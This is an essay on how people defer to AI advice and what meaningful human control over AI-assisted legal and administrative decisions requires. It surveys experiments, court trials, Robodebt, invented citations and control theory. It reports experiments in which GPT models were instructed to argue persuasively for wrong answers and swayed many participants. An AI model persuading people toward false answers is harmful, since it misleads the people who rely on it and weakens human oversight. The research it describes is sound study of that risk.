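Legal procedures give decision-makers ways to respond when they don't know the answer. An official who can't tell from the file whether a back injury prevents work can ask for another medical report, and a judge can ask the parties for further argument. If a fluent AI draft makes the official feel they know enough, they may never ask for the report. The results from the film questions make this plausible, but they don't test it.

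### Tests by other teams

No independent team seems to have repeated Shaw and Nave's experiments exactly. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test. It reports four preregistered experiments, in which the researchers fixed their hypotheses and analyses before looking at the data. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions on science, logic and probability, and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser and answered those again. The researchers could count real changes of mind because they had each person's first answers.

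In the first three experiments, the adviser was GPT-4.5, which was told to argue as persuasively as it could for an assigned answer. In the first four conversations, it was always right for some participants and always wrong for others. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. The table shows how many people then adopted its answer.

| Experiment | Told the right answer after each conversation? | AI right four times | AI wrong four times |
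|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| 2 | No | 90% | 89% |
| 3 | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| 3 | No | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, the AI's record made no significant difference. People began with high trust and lost it only when shown that the AI had been wrong. Experiments 1 and 2 made persuasion easy, because the last question was one the participant had been very unsure about. Experiment 3 made it hard, because the last question was the one each participant had got right with the most confidence (95% on average), and the AI argued for the wrong answer. Among people who had received four wrong arguments and no feedback, 48% still gave up their right answer.

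The AI's arguments seem to account for much of the effect. In the same experiment, a bare message stating the supposedly correct answer persuaded 17% of people, while a conversation persuaded 42%. An AI-drafted refusal also comes with reasons, but a drafting tool is not normally instructed to mislead its user, so the rates in these experiments are probably higher than ordinary use would produce.

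The fourth experiment is relevant to the objection that people would defer just as readily to a confident human. Across all conversations, GPT-5 got people to agree with its assigned answer 83% of the time, compared with 65% for human advisers. But the human advisers were other participants, not experts, and about half the time they had to argue against their own first answer. An experienced specialist might have been as persuasive as GPT-5.

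Other experiments from 2026 had more mixed results. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, where the AI was right three quarters of the time, people rejected about 39% of its wrong advice, nearly twice the rate in Shaw and Nave's first study. They also rejected about 28% of its right advice. Two thirds of their rejections were therefore mistakes, and a manager would have been wrong to take frequent disagreement as a sign of careful review.

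*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports that people who saw a model's leading answers adopted wrong ones more often than not. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the model had got right. On questions it had got wrong, there was no reliable change in their accuracy, whereas accuracy fell in Shaw and Nave's studies. This may be because people exchanged one wrong answer for another.

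The clearest counterexample is *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), in which teams answered questions with AI help and were mostly cautious. Teams with a right answer seldom dropped it for a wrong one from the AI, although the rate rose above 10% when the AI systems agreed on the wrong answer. Teams more often made the opposite mistake of not taking correct advice, and did so 64.5% of the time when they were wrong and one AI agreed with them but another was right. Skill at answering questions did not predict skill at using AI, and some strong teams turned down good advice.

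How often people surrender to wrong AI answers depends on the task, on what they already think and on whether they find out about mistakes. A rate such as 79.8% describes one set of puzzles, so it is not a sound estimate of how many AI-drafted refusals officials sign without thinking.

### From puzzles to case files

Most participants were students or people recruited online. A judge or benefits officer knows far more about the work, which probably helps them resist wrong AI answers. In all four experiments by Jones and colleagues, the surer people were of their first answer, the less likely they were to change it because of the AI. Yet many people who were almost certain of a correct answer still gave it up, so expertise doesn't fully protect against wrong AI answers.

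The puzzles were also quick to check, whereas an official may have to search several hundred pages to check a draft, and so have a stronger motive to accept it. But legal procedure can also provide help that the participants lacked, such as an opposing lawyer with a motive to point out the error. Informed people disagree about the right answer to many legal questions, so an experimenter could not score those decisions as simply right or wrong.

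GPT-4o is an old model by the standards of late 2026, and the experimenters planted its mistakes. Current systems solve puzzles like these easily, but in long legal assignments they are more likely to leave out something required. A reader who is told that the ball costs 10 cents can check that claim, but an omission, such as the missing specialist's letter, gives the reader no claim to check. None of these experiments tested whether people notice omissions.

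An error rate of one half is also much higher than in ordinary office use. Rarer errors harm fewer people, but they also give reviewers less reason to be suspicious. Comparing the experiments can't show which effect is larger, because they differ in their tasks as well as their error rates.

Participants had little to lose beyond small sums of money, whereas a responsible decision-maker signs the result, often has to give reasons, and may face an appeal. Marcoccia and colleagues point to older research in which holding people accountable for accuracy made them rely less on automated aids. But the results on feedback are a reason for caution, because an official may learn of a mistake only if the claimant appeals, perhaps months later. The experiments also lasted a single session, while an official might use the same system every day for years. Shaw and Nave acknowledge that they can't say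 whether trust grows or fades with experience.

The findings on confidence probably transfer better, because they concern how well people can judge their own answers. In Study 3, Shaw and Nave asked participants to rate their confidence after every puzzle, and participants were about equally confident whether the chatbot had been right or wrong. More confident answers were still somewhat more likely to be correct. But an official's sincere report of being sure about a refusal is only weak evidence that the refusal is right, and even weaker evidence that the official worked it out from the file.

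## What happens when judges, officials and lawyers use machine advice

Judges, officials and lawyers know their field and sign their work, so they may treat machine advice differently from people solving puzzles for small sums. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) report the first large field trial of generative AI in a national court system. Working with Pakistan's judiciary, they built a chatbot called JudgeGPT and randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges from 118 district courts to three groups.

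### JudgeGPT in Pakistan's trial courts

JudgeGPT runs on OpenAI's GPT-4 models, which are old by now, and searches about 129,000 Pakistani judgments and statutes. It adds the ten best-matching passages to the judge's question before answering, and its footnotes let the judge open each source.

| Group | Judges | JudgeGPT | Course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted training | 1,197 | Yes | Using JudgeGPT in judicial work and checking its output |
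| General training | 180 | Yes | Technology and law in general |
| Control | 182 | No | Technology and law in general |

The targeted course, which had six 90-minute lectures with practical assignments, greatly increased how much judges used the tool. Compared with the control group, judges who took it logged in about 56 more times and sent 212 more prompts. Judges who had access but took only the general course logged in about 10 more times and sent 25 more prompts.

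Pakistan publishes case statistics by district, not by judge, so Mehmood and colleagues compared districts by the share of their judges who received JudgeGPT and the targeted course in the first wave, in March 2024. The median share was about 20%. They estimate that a district with this share resolved 1,848 more cases a year than it would have with no such judges, an increase equal to 6.3% of the average of about 29,200. Judges did not report working longer hours.

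Appeals fell by less than 1% from a rate of about 19 per 1,000 resolved cases. The fall is not statistically significant under the strictest corrections for testing several outcomes at once, so the safer conclusion is that appeals did not rise.

The 6.3% gain is surprisingly large. If it came entirely from the one judge in five who had the tool, each of them must have resolved nearly a third more cases. But judges with the targeted course sent only about five prompts a week over the first 40 weeks, and the average judge in the trial decides 115 cases a month. That is about one prompt for every five cases, which seems too little to explain such a gain. The course itself may have helped, or districts where many judges volunteered may have been improving anyway, since the number of volunteers in each district was not random. However, Mehmood and colleagues found only small differences in earlier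 years, and the result held when they left out one region at a time. They had only one year of court statistics from after the first wave.

In the chat logs, nearly 60% of judges' prompts to JudgeGPT sought information, such as an explanation of a legal concept. In about a fifth, the judge had apparently already reached a conclusion and wanted JudgeGPT to write, edit or format the text. In another fifth, the judge asked it to assess the right decision, supply the reasoning or write an order with little input. Judges sent about 270,000 prompts, so this last group would come to roughly 54,000.

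In the US survey by Jaitley and colleagues, only 4.5% of federal judges said they used AI to inform decisions. This figure isn't comparable with the Pakistani one, which counts prompts rather than judges. However, logs can record requests that a judge might not mention in a survey. A judge who asks AI for a decision may want something to test their own view against, so asking isn't surrender in itself.

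Targeted training led the judges who took it to use JudgeGPT more to improve and summarise text, and less for open legal questions not tied to a particular law or precedent, which the course had warned were likely to produce hallucinations. From the logs, they also appear to have more often decided first and then had the tool carry out the decision, which is closer to offloading than to surrender. But summarising is riskier than the course assumed, because an omission is harder to notice than an invented precedent.

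The trial did not measure whether judges noticed wrong output. Mehmood and colleagues planted no mistakes and did not record what judges thought before they consulted JudgeGPT, so nobody can calculate how often judges followed its right and wrong answers. Appeals are a poor substitute for that measurement because a losing party has to notice the error and be able to afford a challenge, and the higher courts may take years to reverse a decision.

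Mehmood and colleagues also had a language model compare opinions that the same judge wrote before and after the training. The model picked the later opinion as better in about 59% of comparisons for judges who took the targeted course and 42% for the control group, though the difference could be due to chance. Two Pakistani lawyers agreed with the model's choice about 71% of the time, nearly as often as they agreed with each other. The comparison covered clarity, legal reasoning and the presentation of facts, but an opinion could do well on all three and still misstate the case file.

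### Judges and risk scores

Earlier trials of machine advice give a better idea of how far judges follow it, because the recommendations were simple enough to count. The Public Safety Assessment is a formula that dozens of US jurisdictions use soon after an arrest, when a judge decides whether to release someone without payment or demand cash bail. It uses the person's age and criminal record to score separately their risk of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a violent one. Local rules convert these scores into a recommendation.

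*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed a trial of the formula with 1,891 cases in Dane County, Wisconsin. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer, larger trial with 9,855 cases in four Utah counties. Both trials randomised whether the judge saw the recommendation. The researchers could calculate the recommendation even when the judge didn't see it, so they could also count how often judges' decisions matched advice they had never seen.

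| Share of cases | Wisconsin, hidden | Wisconsin, shown | Utah, hidden | Utah, shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge agreed with the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% | 42.3% | 48.3% |
| Judge was harsher | 9.4% | 7.4% | 52.7% | 46.1% |
| Judge was more lenient | 20.7% | 17.1% | 5.0% | 5.6% |

Seeing the recommendation raised agreement by about six percentage points in both places. When the formula recommended release, Utah judges still demanded cash bail about 72% of the time if they saw the recommendation, compared with 80% if they didn't. The Utah trial is a useful addition because its conditions might have encouraged deference. Judges decided from the paperwork, without a hearing or arguments from lawyers, and the main document was an officer's one- or two-paragraph account.

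It is harder to tell whether the recommendations improved decisions, since nobody can observe what a jailed person would have done if released. Randomisation can get around this problem. Suppose two equally large groups of arrestees contain the same unknown number of people who would commit a crime if released. If judges without the score release 100 of these people and judges with it release 90, the judges with the score have wrongly released ten fewer, however many such people each group contains. The same reasoning applies to people who were needlessly required to post bail.

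Using this method, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in the judges' error rate. They also found that following the formula automatically would have produced more errors than the judges made in predicting both missed court dates and violent crime. The formula tended to recommend cash bail for people who would have caused no trouble, so the Wisconsin judges were right not to defer to it. In Utah, decisions made with the recommendation were more lenient, so they look better the more harm someone thinks cash bail does.

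*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews research on risk scores and concludes that they have had at most modest effects and that the evidence does not suggest judges rely on them too much. It cites research on sentencing in Virginia in which the influence of recommendations shrank over time, the opposite of growing dependence. It also reports that judges in the Wisconsin trial followed the recommendation 70% of the time. The trial's own figures show 75.5% agreement among judges who saw the recommendation and 69.9% among judges who couldn't see it, so most of the agreement would have occurred anyway.

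This is good evidence against the idea that judges will adopt whatever a machine recommends. But frequent disagreement doesn't show that judges catch the machine's mistakes. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe Angelova, Dobbie and Yang's study of 62 bail judges, in which some judges did better than the algorithm when they overruled it and others did worse. The better judges were less likely to release people with violent charges or aggravating circumstances. The worse ones were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a poor predictor of whether someone will misbehave.

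A risk score is also very different from a drafted ruling. It gives the judge a number and a short recommendation to weigh against everything else in the file, whereas a draft arrives with the weighing done and the reasons written. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, an AI system was far more persuasive when it argued for its answer than when it only stated it. The bail trials are therefore weak evidence of how the official in the disability claim would treat a well-argued refusal.

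### Civil servants, recruiters and bankers

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc published three Dutch experiments in 2023, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants made decisions about teachers using a performance prediction that conflicted with other evidence. The researchers told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert in any of the experiments, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc concluded that they had found no evidence of automation bias.

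The finding suggests that civil servants give machine advice no special authority, but it doesn't show that they think for themselves when they receive it. People who deferred uncritically to both sources of advice would produce the same result as people who examined both carefully.

In the second experiment, members of the public were more willing to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence. Civil servants did not show it, possibly because they took part soon after a scandal in which Dutch authorities, relying partly on an algorithm, had wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud.

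The European Commission's Joint Research Centre examined discrimination more directly. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in 2023. Each participant saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan, chose one applicant from each pair, and earned more if that applicant performed well. One group worked alone. Another had a "fair" AI system that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had a "generic" one that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which system they had and warned users of the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

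Participants were equally likely to follow either system, but they didn't follow either very often. Even when the AI's advice clearly favoured one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore call this algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias.

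The generic system changed who was chosen, even though the professionals often disagreed with it. Professionals working alone favoured women over men. With the fair system this gap disappeared, and with the generic system they favoured men. Their bias against Italian applicants persisted with both systems. A small influence on each choice was enough to produce a discriminatory pattern across many choices, so human oversight can fail even when nobody surrenders their judgement to the system.

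Gaudeul and colleagues say participants overrode the fair AI partly to suit their own preferences. In their data, these preferences affected choices about as much without AI, so the AI did not make personal bias more influential. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded from the experiment that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. That is fair, but the professionals were paid to find strong performers, and nobody asked them to correct bias. In follow-up interviews, some said they put their company's interests before their own view of fairness and wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

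These studies seem to contradict the laboratory finding that people adopt most of the wrong answers they consult. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports evidence of automation bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, and notes that its size appears to vary with the task, the interface and accountability. The differences between the studies fit this, since the recruiters and bankers had the applicants' details next to the advice, which came as grades without an argument. Someone with a long file and a persuasive draft has to do much more work to disagree with the advice.

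### Poland's job centres and Australia's Robodebt

Two older government systems show how similar injustices can arise with and without surrender. Both used fixed rules, not language models.

Poland's job centres began profiling unemployed people by computer in 2014. A clerk interviewed each person and entered their answers, and the software assigned one of three categories, which determined what help the person could get. People in the third category, supposedly the furthest from finding work, had little access to training or subsidised jobs. Clerks could change the category but did so in only 0.58% of cases, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group. Poland abolished the system in 2019, after the Constitutional Tribunal had objected to its legal basis.

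The clerks may have agreed with the software, but real agreement does not easily explain why their decisions matched its results in more than 99% of cases. Two independent decision-makers who were each right 95% of the time would disagree far more often, and the clerks had three categories to choose from. The official rate may understate the clerks' influence, because a clerk who disliked a result could also have entered the answers differently.

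Panoptykon gave three reasons for the low rate: clerks lacked time, feared trouble with their supervisors and believed that the computer was objective. A clerk who accepts a category because the computer must be right has surrendered, but one who thinks the category is wrong and leaves it alone for fear of a supervisor has not, because that clerk still formed a judgment. The unemployed person gets the wrong category in both cases, but teaching clerks to be more sceptical would help only with those who trust the computer.

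Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, used software to calculate welfare debts, but it is not a case of cognitive surrender. The welfare agency compared people's annual income in tax records with the income they had declared each fortnight while on benefits. When the figures didn't match, the software could spread the annual income evenly over the year. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months of work and then spent six months on benefits would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, even while earning nothing. The agency then demanded repayment unless the person could disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips several years old.

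Before Robodebt, staff investigated such mismatches themselves and could ask employers for records. The government removed most of this checking, and cases rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week. In 2019, it conceded in court that a debt based on averaged income alone was unlawful. By then, the agency had claimed about A$1.7 billion in such debts from more than 430,000 people.

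Robodebt's decisions were automated, and in most cases no official had to consider the software's answer, so officials were not adopting it without thinking. Government lawyers had warned before the launch that averaging would not be lawful without new legislation, and in 2017 a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled that averaging could not prove a debt. The agency neither appealed nor changed the scheme. More attentive reviewers would not have prevented Robodebt, because the government had removed the reviewers and the agency ignored the people who objected.

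### Invented citations

Public evidence of surrender by lawyers comes mainly from court filings that cite nonexistent cases. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a database of court decisions from around the world that deal with material invented by AI. It passed 500 decisions in November 2025 and has grown since. Some of the people responsible were litigants representing themselves.

When a lawyer signs a filing that relies on an invented case, the citation is unusually clear evidence that the lawyer adopted the AI's answer on at least that point, because nobody can have read a case that doesn't exist. It doesn't show that the lawyer gave no thought to the rest of the argument.

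The count is a poor measure of how common surrender is. Courts receive millions of filings, and the database can include only those in which someone noticed the invented material and a court dealt with it. It also misses less obvious failures, such as a real case that does not support the lawyer's point, or a strong precedent that the AI left out. As the best systems invent less, the number of new cases may fall even if lawyers check AI output less than before.

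Specialised tools have reduced the problem but not eliminated it. Wu cites a 2024 Stanford study in which AI research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters made mistakes in 17% to 33% of queries. Both companies say their tools have improved significantly since then.

In mid-2025, two US federal judges, Julien Xavier Neals of New Jersey and Henry Wingate of Mississippi, also issued rulings containing AI-generated errors. According to Wu, the errors included nonexistent cases, quotations that the plaintiffs had never given and false descriptions of what a complaint alleged. Neals withdrew his opinion, and Wingate replaced his order with a corrected version. The judges attributed the errors to a clerk and an intern who had used AI.

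These rulings are real examples of a judge adopting an AI system's output through someone else's draft. Both judges later said their chambers had issued the drafts before completing the usual checks. Those checks might have caught the nonexistent cases, but catching the false account of the complaint would have required someone to compare the ruling with the complaint, which is much closer to deciding the case. The parties' lawyers noticed the mistakes, but the claimant in the disability example may not have a lawyer.

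Evidence about lawyers' everyday work is much thinner. IDM's *Law Firms Risk 'Cognitive Surrender' to AI* describes *The AI Leadership Challenge in Law*, a report by the behavioural consultancy Positive Group and several research partners. The report warns that dependence on AI is impairing professional judgment, particularly among junior lawyers who use it for routine work. It recommends that firms set out how much human input each kind of task needs and retrain lawyers' habits of thought, a service Positive Group presumably hopes to sell.

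The warning is based on interviews in September and October 2025 with 16 senior leaders at large commercial law firms in six countries, who may well have seen the problem at first hand. One of them, Ben Allgrove of Baker McKenzie, advises treating AI like a junior lawyer, "checking it, questioning it". But the interviews record what leaders think is happening to their juniors, so a firm can't use them to estimate how many of its lawyers would miss a wrong answer.

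## What meaningful human control means

Poland's job-centre clerks could change the category that software gave an unemployed person, but they did so in fewer than 1% of cases. Whether they controlled the outcome depends on what control requires beyond the power to change it. The fullest answers come from work on meaningful human control. This is a relation between people and a system in which outcomes respond to human reasons and can be traced to someone who understands and can change them.

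### From weapons to offices

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. An early use is in *Killer Robots* (2013) by Article 36, a British group that campaigns for controls on weapons. The UK government had promised that weapons would always be under human control, but a Ministry of Defence paper suggested that an unmanned aircraft could lawfully fire based on its own sensors if its control system properly assessed the legal principles.

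Article 36 wanted the government to say how much control it meant, and proposed control over each individual attack. The operator would need adequate information about the target and its surroundings, would have to start the attack by a positive action, and would be accountable for the outcome. The group wrote that someone always sets the limits of a weapon's mission, but "that alone is clearly not sufficient human control". Article 36 (2015) later added that control must be more than a person pressing a button when a computer tells them to, and an official who signs whatever the software drafts is doing much the same.

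The ministry had treated proportionality, the rule that civilian harm must not be excessive compared with the military advantage, as a hard problem for a machine to solve. Article 36 replied that proportionality cannot be computed, because it requires a moral judgment from someone free to obey or break the law. Improving the machines does not weaken this objection or the complaint that the person legally required to decide did not do so.

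The term has since spread to many other fields, including self-driving cars, surgical robots and medical diagnosis (Veluwenkamp, 2022, *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*). Its meaning became looser as it spread. UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, observed that people were dropping the words "over individual attacks", which left it unclear what humans were supposed to control. The same question arises in a benefits agency, which might have firm control over its software and general policy but very little over what happens to a particular claim.

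### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) sets out the most influential theory. It builds on the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza's account of moral responsibility, in which people control an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is their own. If a phobia keeps someone indoors when they see good reason to go out and help a stranger, the process doesn't respond to reasons. If someone acts under brainwashing, the process isn't their own. The paper applies both conditions to people and machines working together.

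Their first condition, tracking, requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant facts and human reasons, so that if these had been different, the outcome would have been different too. Accuracy alone doesn't establish this. They describe an image classifier that told wolves from huskies very well, but did so by detecting snow in the background, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

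In the disability claim, the relevant reasons come from the legal test, which is whether the claimant can do substantial work. If the specialist's letter is strong enough to win the claim, but the claimant is refused whether or not it is in her file, the outcome is not tracking the law. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count the human operators as part of the system, so an official who reads the file can make the outcome track the law even when the software does not. If the official surrenders, the outcome tracks the law only as well as the software does.

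Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, report Veluwenkamp's argument that the reasons a system tracks must be ones that really count for or against an action, not just whatever motivates the person in charge. For example, software that refused more claims whenever the backlog grew might respond perfectly to a manager's wishes, but the size of the backlog has no bearing on whether a claimant can work.

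The second condition is tracing. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven stress that the same person needs both kinds of understanding. They imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but leave responsibility to the commanders, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. In a benefits agency, the software's engineers might know that its summaries sometimes omit documents but regard the official as the one who decides. If the official accepts that role but assumes the summaries are complete, nobody meets the condition.

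Responsibility can also come from an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be unable to drive safely at the moment of the crash, but is responsible for deciding to drink. Similarly, an official who decided last month to stop opening files is responsible for not knowing what is in them today.

These two conditions are weaker than a legal duty to decide in person. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that someone who knowingly settles an important matter by tossing a coin is accountable for the result. An official who has studied the software's track record and knowingly adopts its drafts could likewise meet the tracing condition. If the software applies the law well, the outcome would meet the tracking condition too. The agency would then have meaningful human control over its decisions in this sense, even though nobody had formed a judgment about the claimant. If the official surrenders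 without having studied the software, the outcome does not trace to the official.

### What the official needs

Tracking and tracing are too abstract to build software from. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) turns them into four properties that designers can work towards. The table applies these properties to the disability claim.

| Property | In the disability claim |
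|---|---|
| The system has explicit moral and technical limits and stays within them | The agency decides which claims the software may draft, and excludes those with missing medical records |
| People and software have compatible pictures of the task and of each other's abilities | Both give "substantial work" the same meaning, and the official knows that summaries can omit documents |
| People have the ability and authority that their responsibility requires | The official can reject a draft, and has the time and skill to tell when to do so |
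| Clear links connect the software's actions to people who are aware of their responsibility | The official knows that the refusal is theirs, and records show who approved it and who chose the software |

Cognitive surrender most clearly undermines the third property. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues argue that nobody should have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability. One of their examples is a manager who has the final say over whom to hire but just signs off on an AI system's recommendations. The manager keeps the authority but has little ability to use it well without engaging in the assessment. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues consider all four properties necessary but not sufficient for meaningful human control, and each is a matter of degree.

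In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) focus on the person overseeing the system rather than on the system itself. They treat reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight and ask what the overseer needs in order to reduce it.

| Condition | What it means for the official | Effect of surrender |
|---|---|---|
| Power to intervene | Rejecting the draft changes what happens to the claim | None |
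| Knowledge | The official knows enough about the claim and the software to see when a draft may be wrong | Defeats it |
| Self-control | The official can pay attention, choose to check the file and follow through | May weaken it through habit |
| Fitting intentions | The official wants to decide the claim properly | May weaken them over time |

An official who signs a draft without reading the file has the power to refuse the draft but doesn't know enough to have a reason to. Sterz and colleagues note that when a system is reliable, it is rational for people to turn their attention elsewhere, and that a long period without mishaps can lead to "learned carelessness". They suggest this could count as a loss of self-control or as a change in the person's intentions.

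The other conditions can fail without surrender. Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work. They also point out that people who must file a report after overriding a system may accept an output they doubt if they fear they couldn't justify rejecting it. A Polish clerk thought a category was wrong but left it unchanged for fear of a supervisor. The clerk had knowledge and at least formal power.

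On this account, someone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible, and fitting intentions make a responsible person effective. An official cannot escape responsibility by choosing not to know, for the same reason that applies to the drunk driver. An official who had time to read the file and decided not to is responsible for that decision, whereas one who never had the time may not be.

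### Control, presence, power and liability

A person can take part in a process without controlling it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of someone whose only task is to push a button by reflex when a light goes on. UK data protection law has its own test, called "meaningful human involvement", for when a person's part counts. Having the legal power to override the AI is closer to control than just being present, but it meets only one of Sterz and colleagues' four conditions.

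Legal liability is also different, because some kinds require only a simple causal connection to the harm. A court can therefore make someone pay for harm they could not have prevented. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven insist that the purpose of tracing is to ensure that someone is able and motivated to prevent an accident, not just to find someone to blame afterward.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how a person with limited control over a technology can take the blame when something goes wrong, which protects the technology's reputation. The term refers to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

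One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators shut off emergency cooling pumps because they thought there was too much water in the system. They had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, and the reading they relied on was wrong. The plant's managers had also ignored a recurring fault in the filters. Early headlines blamed human error. Another case is the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car's software had failed to recognise her, and the carmaker's automatic braking was switched off while Uber's software was driving. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the safety driver.

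Elish does not claim that these people did nothing wrong. The operators' actions made the accident worse, and the safety driver may have been watching a television show. Elish objects that public attention settled on the nearest person rather than on those who had designed or managed the system. This doesn't always happen. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, but by the time the public heard of it, investigators had already spent months on the case and found the manufacturer at fault. Elish is writing about how people assign blame, not about legal liability, but expects blame to influence liability.

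Under this concept, people who rely on AI can still be to blame for mistakes. A lawyer who files a brief citing a nonexistent case could usually have discovered the error in minutes by looking up the case. The lawyer also had the power to correct the brief, so the blame is fair. It is much less fair to blame an official for missing one letter in several hundred pages if the agency allowed no time to read them.

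Companies and agencies may find such a person convenient. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) lists the "human-in-the-loop" among the ways AI providers shift liability to users and contractors. Making someone the overseer also does not ensure that they feel responsible. In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants in an experiment oversaw drones. Those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a crash.

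### A rule with no reviewer

Suppose a statute grants a fixed winter payment to every resident over 70, and software pays it with no official involved. The legislature debated the rule, understood it and chose it. If the legislature raises the age to 72, the payments change too. The decisions are fully automated, but they track human reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven expressly allow those reasons to be the legislators', and say that a self-driving car should follow the public authority's traffic rules even where an individual driver reads them differently. Adding a reviewer with personal views about who deserves the payment would make the decisions track the legislature's reasons less closely.

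The tracing condition is harder to meet, because the legislators understood the rule but probably not the software. Someone at the agency has to know how the program decides who counts as a resident and accept that they are responsible for its mistakes. That person also needs the authority to have the program corrected.

Article 36's view that setting limits in advance is not enough was about attacks, which require a judgment about a particular target at a particular time. The winter payment requires no such judgment, so that view does not seem to rule out this arrangement. The disability test does require judgment in each case, because a legislature that asks whether a condition prevents substantial work leaves much of the decision to whoever applies the test. Software applying it would therefore settle questions that the legislature never considered.

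Even a simple rule needs monitoring, because decisions that look right individually can together produce a result nobody wanted. Baum and colleagues imagine an AI secretary that declines meetings for the head of a research group. Each refusal is reasonable, but over a week most of the people turned away are students who need supervision. They recommend that the person in charge set the system's purposes and limits beforehand, specify when it must hand a case to a human, and then inspect the results and revise the instructions. The legislature in the winter-payment example has done only the first part of this.

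Australia's Robodebt scheme also ran on a simple rule. The software did what the people who ran the scheme wanted, but the legislature had not authorised the government to prove debts by averaging income. Meaningful human control does not guarantee good or lawful results. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a commander who knowingly uses a weapon that can't comply with the laws of war may be in full control of it, and is culpable for that reason.

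### Two minutes per file

Suppose a conscientious official has two minutes to review each of the disability drafts, and each draft rests on a 300-page file. The official can reject any draft, pays attention and wants to get the claims right, so the only condition missing is knowledge. The official need not have surrendered, because they may form a real judgment on the few pages they have time to read. But the claimant whose letter is on page 212 is no better off than if the official had signed without looking.

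*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) discusses a similar reviewer, who handles 300 proposals a day from an AI agent. In an eight-hour day without breaks, that leaves 96 seconds for each. The paper concludes that such a reviewer does not meet the tracing condition and is a moral crumple zone, and that the problem should be fixed at the step where the faulty information entered, not with the person asked to catch it. In the disability claim, that is the step where the software selected the documents.

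This conclusion is right for long files but too strong as a general rule. Two minutes may be enough to compare the date on a death certificate with the date on a form. Managers have long asked how many people one supervisor can oversee, a number they call the span of control. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) apply the idea to AI agents and argue that the right number depends on the task, the stakes and the reliability of those involved.

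Control over the disability claims may therefore lie with the manager who set the two-minute limit, provided the manager knows how many mistakes get through and can change the limit. If the manager believes the officials are catching the mistakes, and the officials know they can't, the agency is in the same position as the programmers and commanders who each relied on the other.

### Whether the concept is too vague

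Critics say that meaningful human control is too open-ended to regulate by. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) reports that the United States has called the concept subjective and ambiguous, and itself describes it as more a philosophy of control than an actionable theory. Tracking depends on which reasons are relevant and how much responsiveness is enough, and people can disagree about both. An agency that wants to comply would not know, for example, whether to allow two or twenty minutes per file.

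Alternative terms have not solved the problem. UNA-UK's *New UK position on autonomous weapons* reports that the UK government has preferred "context-appropriate human involvement", but that phrase is at least as vague. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) proposes replacing control with command for military robots, on the grounds that direct human control conflicts with the benefits of autonomy.

Sterz and colleagues reply that they left their conditions vague deliberately, because a single requirement would be too strict for some systems and too lax for others. A factory robot may need a stop button, while a committee that uses AI to rank university applicants may only need to be able to disregard the ranking. *What Makes Creation Human?* (2026) likewise treats the concept's requirements as dependent on its purpose and context.

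That is a good defence of the concept but a weaker argument for writing it into a statute without further detail. Sterz and colleagues themselves criticise the human-oversight article of the EU's AI Act for leaving too much room for interpretation. They offer their four conditions as a framework for courts and standard-setters, but say it is still an open question how effective oversight must be in a given context.

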